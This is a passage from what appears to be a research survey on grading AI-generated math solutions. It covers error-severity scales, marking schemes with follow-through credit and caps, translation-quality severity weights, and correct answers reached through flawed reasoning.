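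The mix of error types depended heavily on the question, so a count of them reflects the questions as well as the people answering. When the task was 940 − 586, careless errors were the largest category in both countries. When the question asked how many boys were in a room of 20 children with four more girls than boys, 78% of the Malaysian errors and 86% of the Australian ones were in transformation.

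Newman's "Careless" category also isn't evidence that the pupil knew what to do, because it collects errors that the interviewer couldn't explain. An AI judge that labels every unexplained error a slip would be guessing in the student's favor.

Computer scientists later found a stricter way to identify systematic errors. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, Brown and Burton (1978) describe a program meant to explain why a student is making a mistake as well as identify it. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) define a "bug" as a precise, faulty variation of a correct procedure. They attribute a bug to a pupil only if it generates the pupil's answers to an entire test.

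Suppose a pupil always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger. The pupil will answer 446 instead of 354 for 940 − 586, and 437 instead of 363 for 950 − 587, but will get 586 − 254 right because no column needs borrowing. Anyone who knows about this bug can predict all three answers digit by digit. Nobody can predict a slip this way, which Brown and VanLehn describe as something the subject did without intending to.

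Their theory of where bugs come from complicates the cause test. They argue that a pupil who is missing part of a procedure gets stuck, for example when the next step is to borrow from a zero, and then improvises a way to continue. The error comes from a gap in knowledge, and the pupil may have improvised the false rule without ever firmly believing it.

A judge with one script can't run Brown and VanLehn's check, but a researcher can ask a model the same kind of question many times. Gull and colleagues wrote 150 problem templates and gave each of eleven models 15 versions of every template with different numbers. Each model failed all 15 versions of at most five templates, but the share of templates on which a model got all 15 right ranged from 31% to 90%. Most failures were therefore intermittent, which looks more like slips than bugs. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model may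 use a false rule on one attempt and the right rule on the next. Some templates also need a different equation when the numbers change, so a gap in knowledge could affect only some versions.

### Reasoning Jury's four levels

A working scale has to turn these distinctions into instructions. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, describe a system from Amazon, released in August 2026, in which several language models look for errors in another model's reasoning and then combine their findings. Each model assigns every error one of four levels:

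- Fatal errors teach a false rule or fact that would carry over to other tasks, such as a wrong formula.
- Major errors are significant but local, such as an arithmetic mistake in one step or a missing constraint.
- Minor errors are small imprecisions that do not affect the outcome.
- Neutral items are differences of approach or style and not really errors.

"Fatal" comes from the false-rule test and "minor" from the effect test. By these definitions, B is fatal, and A and C are major. D fits two levels because it is an arithmetic mistake in one step and does not affect the outcome. The upside-down formula for the hydraulic radius could be fatal or minor.

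A's wrong sum is rated "major" on a scale meant partly for filtering training data, where there is less reason to be lenient with the solver. The rating may seem harsh next to the scale of 7, 6, 1 and 0 that some olympiad graders use, which might deduct only one mark for a slip like that.

The definitions don't fully determine how judges use the labels. The paper's main example of a fatal error comes from an olympiad solution, which claims that every root of a certain polynomial other than 1 has absolute value below 1. This is false even in the simplest case, where the polynomial is r² + r − 2 and the other root is −2. But the claim concerns one family of polynomials and would not obviously spoil a solution to a different problem. In explaining its label, the judge stresses that the rest of the argument depends on the claim, which is a reason based on the effect test.

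The severity labels track whether the final answer is correct. Wang and colleagues ran the system on solutions by Nemotron 3 Super, an open model from Nvidia, to the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Solutions with correct answers had 0.17 fatal errors on average, and those with wrong answers had 2.31. For errors of all levels, the averages were 0.99 and 4.86, a much smaller proportional gap. This is some evidence that the "fatal" label identifies errors that matter, but the judges may have noticed that an answer was wrong and labelled the errors accordingly instead of applying the definition.

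The published instructions also give every step that builds on an error the same severity as the error. Under that rule, A's square root and final value are major errors too, although A calculated both correctly from the wrong sum. A count of major errors would depend on how much the solver wrote after going wrong.

### How many levels can graders use?

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026), a benchmark released that June, uses a finer scale, scoring short factual answers from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5. For example, a wrong middle name scores 1, a wrong year for a major event scores 2, an answer built around a wrong central claim scores 3, and an answer that invents a statute or court case scores 4. This scale also mixes effect with cause, because the lower levels depend on how badly a reader would be misled, while the top two depend on whether the model made something up.

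In a pilot study, one expert scored 100 answers and reliably distinguished six of the nine levels. The expert used the half-levels (0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5) less often than the whole ones, and the AI judges used them even less often. With only one rater, the study can't show whether two people would assign an answer the same level.

A larger study had three experts score 519 answers and measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers and not from the graders. The correlation was 0.66 for one expert, 0.85 for the average of three, and 0.374 for a single AI judge on the main data.

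A rule of thumb from educational measurement uses the reliability of scores, R, to estimate how many levels of severity they can separate. The spread of true severity divided by the typical grading error is G = √(R / (1 − R)). If neighbouring levels must be three grading errors apart, the scores can separate about (4G + 1) / 3 levels.

| Grader | Reliability | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 0.66 | 2.2 |
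| Average of three experts | 0.85 | 3.5 |
| One AI judge | 0.374 | 1.4 |

These figures are rough because the formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which severity scores rarely do. The comparison also favors the experts, because their 519 answers were chosen to span the severity range, and a wide spread raises the intraclass correlation. Still, it seems that one expert could separate serious errors from mild ones but do little more, and one AI judge could barely do that.

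A scale can reasonably have more levels than one grader can tell apart, because averaging several graders' scores recovers some of the finer information. A grader unsure whether to give a 1 or a 2 also loses nothing by writing 1.5. But a one-level difference between two individual scores means very little.

Wang argues that users must keep all nine levels. The benchmark ranks models by how quickly their errors become rarer as severity rises, and merging the nine levels into seven or five produced rankings that correlated with the original at only 0.43 and 0.16. This could also mean that the ranking depends on distinctions graders make poorly, in which case the finer scale gives a false sense of precision.

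These numbers don't transfer directly to derivations, which may be easier or harder to score than factual answers. The graders of research mathematics in the previous section often disagreed even on a four-point scale, which gives little reason to add more points. DeepSeek used three levels to train its proof-writing model DeepSeekMath-V2. Three or four levels, each with concrete examples, seem a sensible start, with more graders per script if the results need finer distinctions.

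### What errors do current models make?

The choice of severity test would matter less if models mostly made slips. Gull and colleagues had engineering experts read 137 wrong answers from four models, with three experts per answer. The experts assigned the first category that applied from a list that ran from invented facts, through wrong setups and wrong formulas, to calculation mistakes, so an expert chose the calculation label only after finding nothing more basic wrong.

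| Difficulty | Calculation slips | Conceptual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88% | 8% |
| Intermediate | 58% | 33% |
| Advanced | 57% | 34% |

Conceptual errors here combine invented facts, wrong setups and wrong formulas. In most of the remaining readings, the expert found no error. Slips are the largest category at every difficulty level, but conceptual errors are about four times as common on intermediate problems as on easy ones, and hardly increase on harder ones.

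The experts agreed closely on the categories, with a kappa of 0.91, while the graders of research mathematics agreed less on conceptual errors. Exam-style engineering problems are probably easier to diagnose than research mathematics. The fixed order of categories should also help, because two experts who find the same two mistakes will choose the same label.

The proportions varied a lot between models. Slips made up 75% of the readings for GPT-5.4 mini and 44% for gpt-oss-20b, the weakest of the four. When Gull and colleagues supplied the governing equations, gpt-oss-20b's score rose from 0.810 to 0.878, partly because it left fewer answers blank. The equations made no clear difference to GPT-5.4 mini or Claude Sonnet 5. Supplying equations is a useful check on the cause test because it should help a model that lacks the right formula but not one that merely miscalculates.

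The share of slips also depends on how the researchers ran the models. GPT-5.4 mini answered without extended reasoning in the sample the experts read. With reasoning switched on, its score on the full set rose from 0.852 to 0.969, so many of those slips would presumably have disappeared.

A study from September 2026 found a different mix. Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, sorted the errors in 583 wrong answers to MATH, a set of school and competition problems, into 21 classes. Some answers had errors in more than one class. The most common classes were:

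- applying a theorem whose conditions did not hold, or mishandling its conclusion (77)
- misreading a figure, table or graph (69)
- miscalculating with numbers (61)
- drawing a conclusion that did not follow (57)
- ignoring a condition in the problem (53).

Misremembered theorems and formulas accounted for only 19. So the model usually recalled the theorem correctly but failed to check that it applied. The false-rule test is hardest to use on errors of this kind. The effect test is least helpful for another 37 answers, in which the model derived the correct result but wrote a different value as its final answer. These answers are wrong, but the cause is trivial and the fix is to copy one value correctly.

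All 583 answers came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model that is far behind current ones. The problems differ too. Engineering questions involve awkward decimals that make calculation slips more likely, while MATH problems tend to have neat numbers and depend on choosing the right theorem. The two studies don't really contradict each other, because the kind of error depends on the problem, as it did when the Year 7 pupils made different errors on 940 − 586 and on the puzzle about boys and girls.

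Both studies covered only wrong answers, so they could not count conceptual errors that happen to give the right answer, like B's, or harmless slips, like D's. Gull and colleagues checked separately for arithmetic slips behind correct answers, using a program that recalculates each displayed sum. It flagged a sum in 0.6% to 23.2% of correct answers, depending on the model. The program cannot detect a false rule, so conceptual errors in solutions with correct answers remain largely uncounted.

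### Does a diagnosis help?

Severity labels might also help the model that made the error. Wang and colleagues tested something close to this with Nemotron 3 Super's AIME solutions. The model had written 64 solutions to each of 30 problems, and the judges found at least one error above the neutral level in 877 of the 1,920 solutions. Of those, 505 already had the correct answer.

The model then retried each of the 877 in two ways. In one, it saw its old solution and the locations of the faulty steps. In the other, it also saw a description of each error and its severity.

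| Feedback | Correct after retry | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations only | 624 of 877 (71.2%) | 146 of 372 | 27 of 505 |
| Locations, diagnosis and severity | 668 of 877 (76.2%) | 181 of 372 | 18 of 505 |

The fuller feedback corrected more wrong answers and made fewer right answers wrong. Wang and colleagues also compared the results problem by problem, because solutions to the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. The average gain was 4.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 6.1. The fuller feedback did better on 15 problems, worse on one, and the same on 13.

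The model received the diagnosis and the severity label together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The diagnosis seems more likely to have helped. A solver who learns that log a + log b is not log(a + b) can fix the step, but the word "fatal" doesn't show what to change. A third set of retries with the diagnosis and no severity label would show whether the label adds anything.

Wang and colleagues did not validate the severity labels against human judgements either. When they tested the system on human-annotated solutions, they treated minor, major and fatal errors the same and scored only whether it found the faulty steps, so a judge that labelled every error fatal could still do well.

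## Turning errors into marks

After labelling how severe each error is, an examiner still has to convert the labels into marks. If solution A contains a miscalculation and solution B uses a false rule, the examiner has to decide how much credit each one keeps. A marking scheme specifies most of this before anyone reads the scripts.

### The parts of a scheme

Schemes for long solutions mostly use four devices:

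- A checkpoint gives marks for a specific piece of progress, and marks from different checkpoints add up.
- A deduction takes away a fixed number of marks for a specific fault.
- A cap limits the total that a solution with a given fault can get.
- A zero-credit item is something that looks like progress but earns nothing.

Ma and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a marking scheme for each problem, with at least 4 of the 7 marks for the main idea and at most 3 for routine work. They based this layout on advice from Evan Chen, who has written marking schemes for USEMO, an American olympiad.

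School exam boards often don't deduct marks. For example, the Scottish Qualifications Authority's *Mathematics Marking Guidance* (2024) tells markers that candidates accumulate marks for what they demonstrate and don't lose any for errors or omissions. The only penalty for an error is then the marks it stops the solver from earning. This keeps marking simple, but a solver who makes a serious mistake on a one-mark line misses only one mark.

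Many boards also separate marks for method from marks for accuracy. In Pearson Edexcel's *General Marking Guidance*, a method mark is for "knowing a method and attempting to apply it", and a solver can get an accuracy mark only after earning the method mark it belongs to, unless the accuracy mark is unconditional. The scheme therefore applies the cause test of severity, since a slip loses an accuracy mark, while a conceptual error loses the method mark and every accuracy mark that depends on it.

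Examiners still need rulings on which errors are method errors and which are accuracy errors. In its answers to teachers' questions about mechanics, Pearson Edexcel (2024) treats a missing g (the acceleration due to gravity) as an accuracy error when a student resolves forces, but a missing mass as a method error. The distinction seems a bit arbitrary, since in both cases the student has left one symbol out of a product, but a published ruling at least means every examiner treats each omission the same way.

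### A seven-point scheme at work

The first section's scheme for Problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad shows how these devices interact. The problem concerns a real polynomial P of degree n, with no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. For some k smaller than n, every real polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one zero coefficient. The solver must prove that P has a nonreal root.

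The proof assumes that all the roots are real and looks for a contradiction:

1. Keep only k + 1 of the roots, so that n = k + 1. (1 mark)
2. Dividing P by one of its n factors x + rᵢ leaves a polynomial Pᵢ of degree k, which must have a zero coefficient. The first and last coefficients can't be zero, so n polynomials share n − 2 possible positions. Two of them, say P₁ and P₂, must have a zero in the same position, xᵐ. (2 marks)
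3. Let Q be P with both factors removed, and let bₘ be its coefficient of xᵐ. The two zeros give r₂bₘ + bₘ₋₁ = 0 and r₁bₘ + bₘ₋₁ = 0. Subtracting gives (r₁ − r₂)bₘ = 0. The roots are different, so bₘ = 0 and therefore bₘ₋₁ = 0. (2 marks)
4. A polynomial with two neighbouring zero coefficients cannot have roots that are all real and distinct. But Q's roots are real and distinct, which is a contradiction. (2 marks, or 1 for a partial proof of this lemma)

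Suppose a solver completes the first three steps and proves part of the lemma. The checkpoints add up to 6, but the cap for a flawed lemma is 5. The solver therefore keeps the sixth mark only if the grader decides the lemma is incomplete rather than flawed, and graders differ on such judgements.

The cap of 3 for stopping after step 2 changes nothing, because steps 1 and 2 are together worth 3 marks. A proof that doesn't justify the reduction in step 1 is also capped at 6, but it would normally have lost the mark for that step already.

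The zero-credit list includes working through specific examples and noting that no root is zero. Without it, a model could earn marks by writing down relevant facts. Experts who reviewed marking schemes for Ma and colleagues thought the most important fault to fix was giving credit for merely stating a lemma, definition or formula. Several schemes also deducted marks for minor calculation errors, although the instructions forbade it. In one round, both experts still rated 35 of 36 schemes at least 2 out of 3 for quality.

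The experts also noticed that the model tended to divide the marks among the steps of the official solution. For one USEMO problem, Chen's own scheme based marks on how strong a bound the solver proved. That approach seems better where it's possible, because solvers can earn credit for progress by a route nobody anticipated.

### Marking the four solutions

In a simple scheme for the equation log₂(x) + log₂(3x − 4) = 2, a solver earns the accuracy mark by finding both roots of the resulting quadratic correctly.

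| Checkpoint | Marks | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the law of logarithms | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Removes the logarithm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses a valid method to solve the equation | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finds both roots accurately | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rejects the bad root | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 5 | 1 or 2 | 5 | 5 |

B removes the logarithm correctly after using the false rule, but then has only a linear equation to solve. Whether that deserves the method mark is a judgement call. B's final answer of 2 is correct but earns nothing here because the accuracy mark depends on the method.

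D's lost mark is more debatable, since writing 2/3 for −2/3 did no harm. D would not get Pearson Edexcel's "correct solution only" mark, which requires that part of the question to contain no errors. SQA forgives some slips. For example, a candidate who leaves out the brackets in a product but then expands it correctly gets full credit, because the next line shows what the candidate meant. D doesn't quite qualify, because D went on to treat 2/3 as the root and explained why it had to be rejected.

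Ma and colleagues' instructions for writing marking schemes are more lenient. Slips in notation, arithmetic or wording lose no marks unless they break the argument. Correcting D's sign error changes neither the conclusion nor the reason for it, so D would probably get all 6 marks.

Taking one mark from D seems fair in an exam that tests whether students can solve quadratics, but taking any seems wrong if the question is whether D has shown that x = 2. SQA markers put a tilde beside a minor error that they have noticed but are not penalising. An AI judge could do the same in such cases by reporting the slip without deducting a mark.

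The totals also don't show what went wrong. A, C and D all get 5, although a teacher would tell A to check the arithmetic, C to test both roots in the original equation, and D to watch the signs. Reporting the marks for each checkpoint separates C from the other two, but A and D still have identical columns, even though only one of them has the right answer. A solver who combines the logarithms correctly and then stops gets 2 marks, and B might get the same total. A judge should therefore return a list of errors as well as the marks.

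### Follow-through credit

Solver A gets a mark for rejecting a negative root even though A's value for that root is wrong. This is follow-through credit, which rewards later steps that are right given an earlier wrong result. To award it, a grader checks each line against the solver's previous line instead of against the reference solution. With A's 54 under the square root, the quadratic formula gives about 1.89 and −0.56, and A is right to reject −0.56. AI judges sometimes withhold this credit and fail everything after the first error.

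Exam boards agree on the principle but differ on how far to apply it. The College Board's *2002 AP Physics Scoring Guidelines* usually give full credit for part (b) when a student correctly uses a wrong answer from part (a). An International Baccalaureate scheme, *Mathematics analysis and approaches paper 1 TZ2 SL markscheme*, is stricter within a single part. After an error, the student can still earn method marks, but no more accuracy marks, for work that uses it. A's total of 5 therefore depends on counting the rejection of the root as method. If it counts as accuracy, A gets 4 and loses two marks for one wrong sum.

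One limit on follow-through credit applies when the error makes the remaining work easier. Without this limit, a solver could gain by making mistakes that simplify the problem. SQA gives marks for later work only if it is about as difficult as the work in the marking scheme, and the International Baccalaureate tells examiners to use discretion and award fewer marks. B might therefore not get the mark for solving the equation, because B's version, 4x − 4 = 4, takes a line or two and has no second root to reject.

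The other limit applies when the result is absurd, such as a speed greater than that of light (the College Board's example) or a probability above 1 (the International Baccalaureate's). For the logarithmic equation, suppose a solver miscopies the quadratic as 3x² + 4x − 4 = 0 and gets the roots 2/3 and −2. Both are below 4/3, so a solver who rejects both and concludes there is no solution has followed through properly. A solver who reports 2/3 should lose the final mark as well, because substituting it into the original equation gives the logarithm of −2.

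A student also has to show some working. Another International Baccalaureate scheme, *Mathematical studies paper 1 SL markscheme*, normally gives no marks for a follow-through answer without working, because the examiner can't see where the answer came from.

"Show that" questions need a separate rule because the student already knows the result. SQA normally withholds the last mark from anyone who reaches the result after an error. If a wrong line leads to the right result, there is probably a second mistake or some fudging in between. Similarly, every step after a false lemma in an Olympiad proof may be valid, but the solver still hasn't proved the theorem, so capping the score makes more sense than giving full follow-through credit.

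Criley, in *How Are Proofs Graded?*, describes a different system for logic students. He deletes wrong and unnecessary steps, completes the proof in as few steps as possible, and gives credit for the share of the finished proof that the student contributed. A necessary step with a wrong justification gets at least half credit. This is close to the repair test of severity, and it works for a proof by any route. It suits calculations less well. If A's solution takes six lines, the wrong sum forces the grader to replace the roots, the rejected value and the answer, so A keeps only half the credit.

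### Double penalty

A double penalty occurs when a grader deducts marks twice for the same flaw. This can happen when a wrong value appears on several lines and the grader doesn't give follow-through credit. SQA also tells markers to penalise a repeated error only once within a question, although they can penalise it again in another question.

The marking scheme can also cause a double penalty when one flaw makes the solver miss a checkpoint and triggers a deduction. In the olympiad scheme, one example of a minor gap is failing to use the fact that r₁ and r₂ are different, but step 3 depends on that fact. A grader could withhold one of the two marks for step 3, then apply the 1-mark deduction for the gap, and give the proof 5 when it should get 6.

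Ma and colleagues describe a more extreme version, in which a single conceptual error can make a solution miss several checkpoints and then trigger a deduction for a major error, so a solution that makes substantial progress can still score 0. In their example, the model DeepSeek-R1 answered a problem from the 2022 Putnam competition for undergraduates. It handled several cases correctly but ended with a wrong expression that contradicted its earlier reasoning.

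Under their instructions for writing schemes, only the largest deduction applies and the score never goes below 0. This stops deductions from being added together, but a deduction can still be added to the marks lost at missed checkpoints. A better rule would be to subtract, for each flaw, the larger of the marks lost at checkpoints and the marks lost in deductions, instead of their sum. In the olympiad example both amounts are 1, so the proof gets 6. If the logarithm scheme had a 2-mark deduction for a false rule, B would lose nothing more, having already lost at least 4 marks at the checkpoints.

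Caps follow this rule automatically, because a cap has no effect on a total that is already below it. But they can also leave a second, unrelated flaw unpenalized.

Schemes can also give double credit. A solver could prove the olympiad lemma with either Rolle's theorem or Descartes' rule of signs. Someone who gets halfway by both methods should get 1 mark, not 2. To prevent this, Ma and colleagues have the grader score each route separately and count only the best score.

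### Letting an error spread

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a labeling rule called error propagation, which does the opposite of follow-through credit. Experts labeled 8,509 steps taken by AI agents, which are models that use tools such as web search to carry out tasks. A step gets +1 if it is correct and useful, 0 if it makes little difference, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. After an error, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the error or starts an independent part of the task.

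Like the similar rule in *Reasoning Jury*, it would be harsh on A. If A's solution has seven steps and the wrong sum is the fourth, six steps count as right under follow-through credit but only three under error propagation. But the rule makes sense for agents, because an agent that looks up the wrong person and then correctly reads that person's date of birth hasn't made any progress.

Fan and colleagues tested whether propagation helps a judge choose the best of eight attempts at tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The judge first predicted which attempts had succeeded and then used its step labels to choose among them. The table shows how often the chosen attempt was correct, including when the judge used only its prediction of success.

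| Judge | Prediction only | Labels with propagation | Labels without propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 49.1% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 56.6% | 64.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 56.6% | 58.5% | 52.8% |

Propagation helped the two stronger judges and hurt the weakest. Without it, the stronger judges chose worse attempts than they did with no step labels. Fan and colleagues suggest that propagation helps when a judge can reliably tell which later steps an error has affected.

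The evidence is thin, though. All these percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 53, so the test probably had 53 tasks. That means the last two columns differ by 2, 7 and 3 tasks, and differences of 2 or 3 could easily be chance.

Even if the result holds up, it isn't an argument against follow-through credit in exams. A's later steps show that A can use the quadratic formula, but 1.89 is still wrong. Error propagation seems better for choosing a solution to rely on, and follow-through credit seems better for measuring what the solver can do.

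Fan and colleagues also found that the share of correct steps can be a misleading score. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 completed the fewest tasks of any agent but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks and so had less chance to make further errors. A marking scheme with a fixed total avoids this problem because missing steps earn no marks.

### How far apart should the grades be?

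A scheme that sorts solutions into grades also has to give each grade a value. Luong and colleagues use four:

| Grade | Marks | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | complete and rigorous |
| Almost | 6 | minor errors |
| Partial | 1 | mostly wrong, with some relevant results |
| Incorrect | 0 | completely wrong or irrelevant |

Human experts can still give any whole mark from 0 to 7. But for a benchmark of 1,000 graded proofs, Luong and colleagues reduced the marks to these four grades to limit noise from fine distinctions.

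Giving 6 points for "almost" and 1 for "partial" makes a nearly finished proof worth almost as much as a finished one, and a fragment worth very little. That seems reasonable for olympiad problems, where finding the main idea is usually most of the work. But the large gap can decide who wins. For example, a solver who gets "almost" on two problems outscores one who gets one "correct" and one "partial".

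| Values of the four grades | Two "almost" | One "correct", one "partial" |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 6, 1, 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 7, 3, 1, 0 | 6 | 8 |

All three scales put the grades in the same order, yet each gives a different result. The two "almost" solutions score higher only if "almost" is worth more than the average of "correct" and "partial". Careful grading can't settle whether it is, because that depends on how much a finished proof is worth compared with a nearly finished one.

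The spacing between marks also affects the judge's measured error. On the 7, 6, 1, 0 scale, mistaking "almost" for "partial" is an error of 5 marks, but mistaking "correct" for "almost" is an error of 1. A judge's mean absolute error therefore depends heavily on how well it separates "almost" from "partial". With equal spacing, both mistakes would count the same.

### Severity weights in translation

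Translation assessors have used fixed severity weights for years. In a system called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an assessor gives each error a severity and multiplies it by a set number. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, give the default multipliers as 0 for neutral, 1 for minor, 5 for major and 25 for critical. The total penalty is

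Σ (number of errors × severity multiplier × weight for the type of error),

which the assessor then divides by the number of words. Many systems automatically fail a translation with one critical error.

Lommel and colleagues justify the steep increase by pointing out that more severe errors carry more risk and have more impact. That is a good reason for unequal weights, but it doesn't explain why a major error should count five times as much as a minor one, rather than three or ten times.

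In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) chose their weights for translation errors partly by experiment. They set a minor error at 1 and tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error. A weight of 5 best balanced a stable ranking of translation systems with the ability to tell the systems apart. They dropped the "critical" level because they expected the line between major and critical to be highly subjective. They also set minor punctuation errors at 0.1, since these don't change the meaning and are easy to fix automatically.

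*Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) compares four sets of weights for minor, major and critical errors. Ranking stability was 0.27 with weights of 1, 5 and 10, and about 0.05 with each of the other sets, including 1, 5 and 25. Even 0.27 is low, since 1 means identical rankings, and it is odd that raising the top weight from 10 to 15 lowers it so much. These results are weak evidence for a top weight of 10 and no evidence for the default of 25.

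The choice of top weight would matter for mathematics too. Suppose B's false rule counts as critical and a wrong sum like A's counts as major. B's error is then as bad as five wrong sums if the top weight is 25, but as bad as two if it is 10. A solution with three wrong sums would therefore do better than B on the first scale and worse on the second.

Dividing the penalty by the length of the work makes less sense in mathematics than in translation. A long translation with one bad sentence is still mostly usable, whereas one false step can ruin a derivation however many correct lines surround it. Even in translation, Lommel and colleagues quote a large buyer who found such scores too harsh on short samples and too lenient on long ones. The buyer might fail a single page for one major error, but would fail a seven-page sample for three or four, rather than the seven that dividing by length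 implies.

The best justification for a set of weights would be evidence about the consequences of errors. Lommel and colleagues suggest that a client might accept 5 penalty points per thousand words in a legal translation, but 28 in technical help that users write for each other. A teacher deciding who needs more help could weight each kind of error by how well it predicts failure on the next test. An engineer could weight errors by how much harm would come from acting on the wrong result.

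Another option is to have experts give overall marks to complete solutions, then find the weights that best reproduce those marks and test the weights on new problems. This would make a judge agree more closely with the experts, but the judge would also copy any habit the experts share of penalising certain errors too heavily or too lightly.

Stable rankings are not enough on their own, because ranking solutions by length would be stable too. Without better evidence for the weights, researchers should at least report results on several reasonable scales. If one model wins on the 7, 6, 1, 0 scale and loses on 7, 3, 1, 0, the grades don't show which model is better.

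## Scoring right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Solution B reached x = 2 by a false rule and kept 1 or 2 of 6 marks under the scheme in the previous section. Solution D also reached x = 2 despite an error, but kept 5 or 6. To score such solutions, a grader needs to know whether the working supports the answer. It also helps to know how often correct answers lack that support.

### Six kinds of flaw behind a right answer

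Mang and colleagues built their catalogue of flaws from 170 school and competition problems. A small model, trained only to get final answers right, wrote four solutions to each. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways correct answers came from faulty work, and four annotators with advanced training in mathematics checked the solutions and refined the list.

| Kind of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
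| Inductive overgeneralisation | tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares that n² + n is always even | 21 |
| Outcome irrelevance | gets −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |
| Neglected preconditions | divides by x without ruling out x = 0; the true value is 2 | 34 |
| Unverified assumptions | assumes that the largest triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 |
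| Numerical coincidence | gets a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for numerator plus denominator | 22 |
| Miracle steps | solves a wrong equation to get x = −827, then writes the correct x = 73 | 21 |

An error is harmless if the working still contains a valid argument for the answer without it. The outcome irrelevance category comes closest to this, but Mang and colleagues also use it for pairs of errors that cancel out. If two wrong sums happen to add up to the right total, the working contains no valid argument for that total.

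Neglected preconditions, the largest category, are usually easy to repair. A solver who divided by x can add a line to rule out x = 0. The omission still matters, because a similar missing check let a false root into solution C.

The other four kinds make up 82 of the 131 flaws. In all of them the written argument doesn't establish the answer, but some are worse than others. Someone who checks three cases, or assumes that the triangle is equilateral, has said something true but still has to prove it, which may be most of the problem. An argument that relies on a numerical coincidence or a miracle step usually can't be completed, and the grader would have to replace it.

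Two solutions to the same problem show the difference. A point goes through six rounds, each of which reflects it in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. It ends at (−7, −1), and the solver has to find where it started. One solution treated each move as a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. It got the right answer only because two rounds always return a point to where it was. The other solution proved that two rounds cancel, concluded that six do as well, and then wrote (7, 1) for (7, 3) in an unnecessary check at the end. Mang and colleagues list a flaw in both solutions, but the second deserves full or nearly full marks.

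### Did the model already know the answer?

A miracle step, one of the six kinds of flaw, states the correct value without deriving it. To see where the value might come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems on which the model had produced a miracle step, and for 63% of those on which it had produced other kinds of flaw. The figure for all problems ranged from 33% to 73% across the four benchmarks.

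Mang and colleagues think the model probably memorised some answers during its original training on web text and can output them when its derivation fails. They argue that easy problems and random guessing don't explain enough of the right answers. The model solved fewer than 20% of the competition-level problems on a single attempt, so they weren't simply easy. AIME answers run from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. The model also did about as well on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems where the answer can be a formula or a function.

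This is reasonable evidence that the model had a shortcut to the answer, but weaker evidence that the shortcut was memory. For example, the AIME problem whose answer is 809 asks how many whole numbers up to 2024 have a certain property. The model's candidates included 1012, 1350, 675 and 506, which are a half, two thirds, a third and a quarter of 2024, give or take rounding. Since 809 is very close to two fifths of 2024, this looks more like educated guessing than recall.

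The gap between 83% and 63% may also be less reliable than it looks. If the 83% comes from about 20 problems, as the count of 21 miracle steps suggests, its standard error alone is about 8 percentage points. Mang and colleagues describe the link with memorisation as correlational.

Unsound reasoning can also reach right answers that the model cannot have memorised. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models, released in 2024, on problems from two competitions held in 2026. An AI judge rejected the reasoning in 38% of the solutions that reached the right answer. The judge may have been wrong about some of these, and the rejected solutions may not all contain miracle steps.

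### Why hard problems produce more lucky answers

A lucky answer needs an unsound solution that happens to hit the target. Let s be the share of solutions that are sound, c the chance that a sound solution ends in the right answer, and g the chance that an unsound one does. Among correct answers, the share that rest on unsound work is

(1 − s)g / [(1 − s)g + sc].

Suppose 95% of sound solutions reach the correct answer (c), allowing for slips at the end, and 10% of unsound solutions do (g). If 60% of 1,000 solutions are sound, 570 are sound and correct and 40 are unsound and correct, so the unsound share of correct answers is 40/610, or 6.6%. On harder problems, where only 10% of solutions are sound, the counts are 95 and 90, and the unsound share is 48.6%.

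| Chance that unsound work hits the answer | 60% of solutions sound | 10% of solutions sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 8.7% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 48.6% |
| 25% (a four-way multiple choice) | 14.9% | 70.3% |

So the share of right answers that are lucky can rise sevenfold without the solver becoming more careless or luckier, because the solver produces fewer sound solutions. A rate measured on one set of problems is a poor guide to the rate on another.

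The more attempts a model gets, the more likely it is to reach a right answer by wrong reasoning. If a model can't solve a problem soundly but each attempt has a 1% chance of hitting the answer anyway, the chance of at least one hit in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or 47%. Taşaltı and colleagues compared the share of problems a model solves when only the answer counts with the share it solves when a judge must also approve the reasoning. For the Qwen2.5 models, the average gap was 2.7 percentage points with one attempt per problem and 19.7 points with 64.

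### How common are lucky answers?

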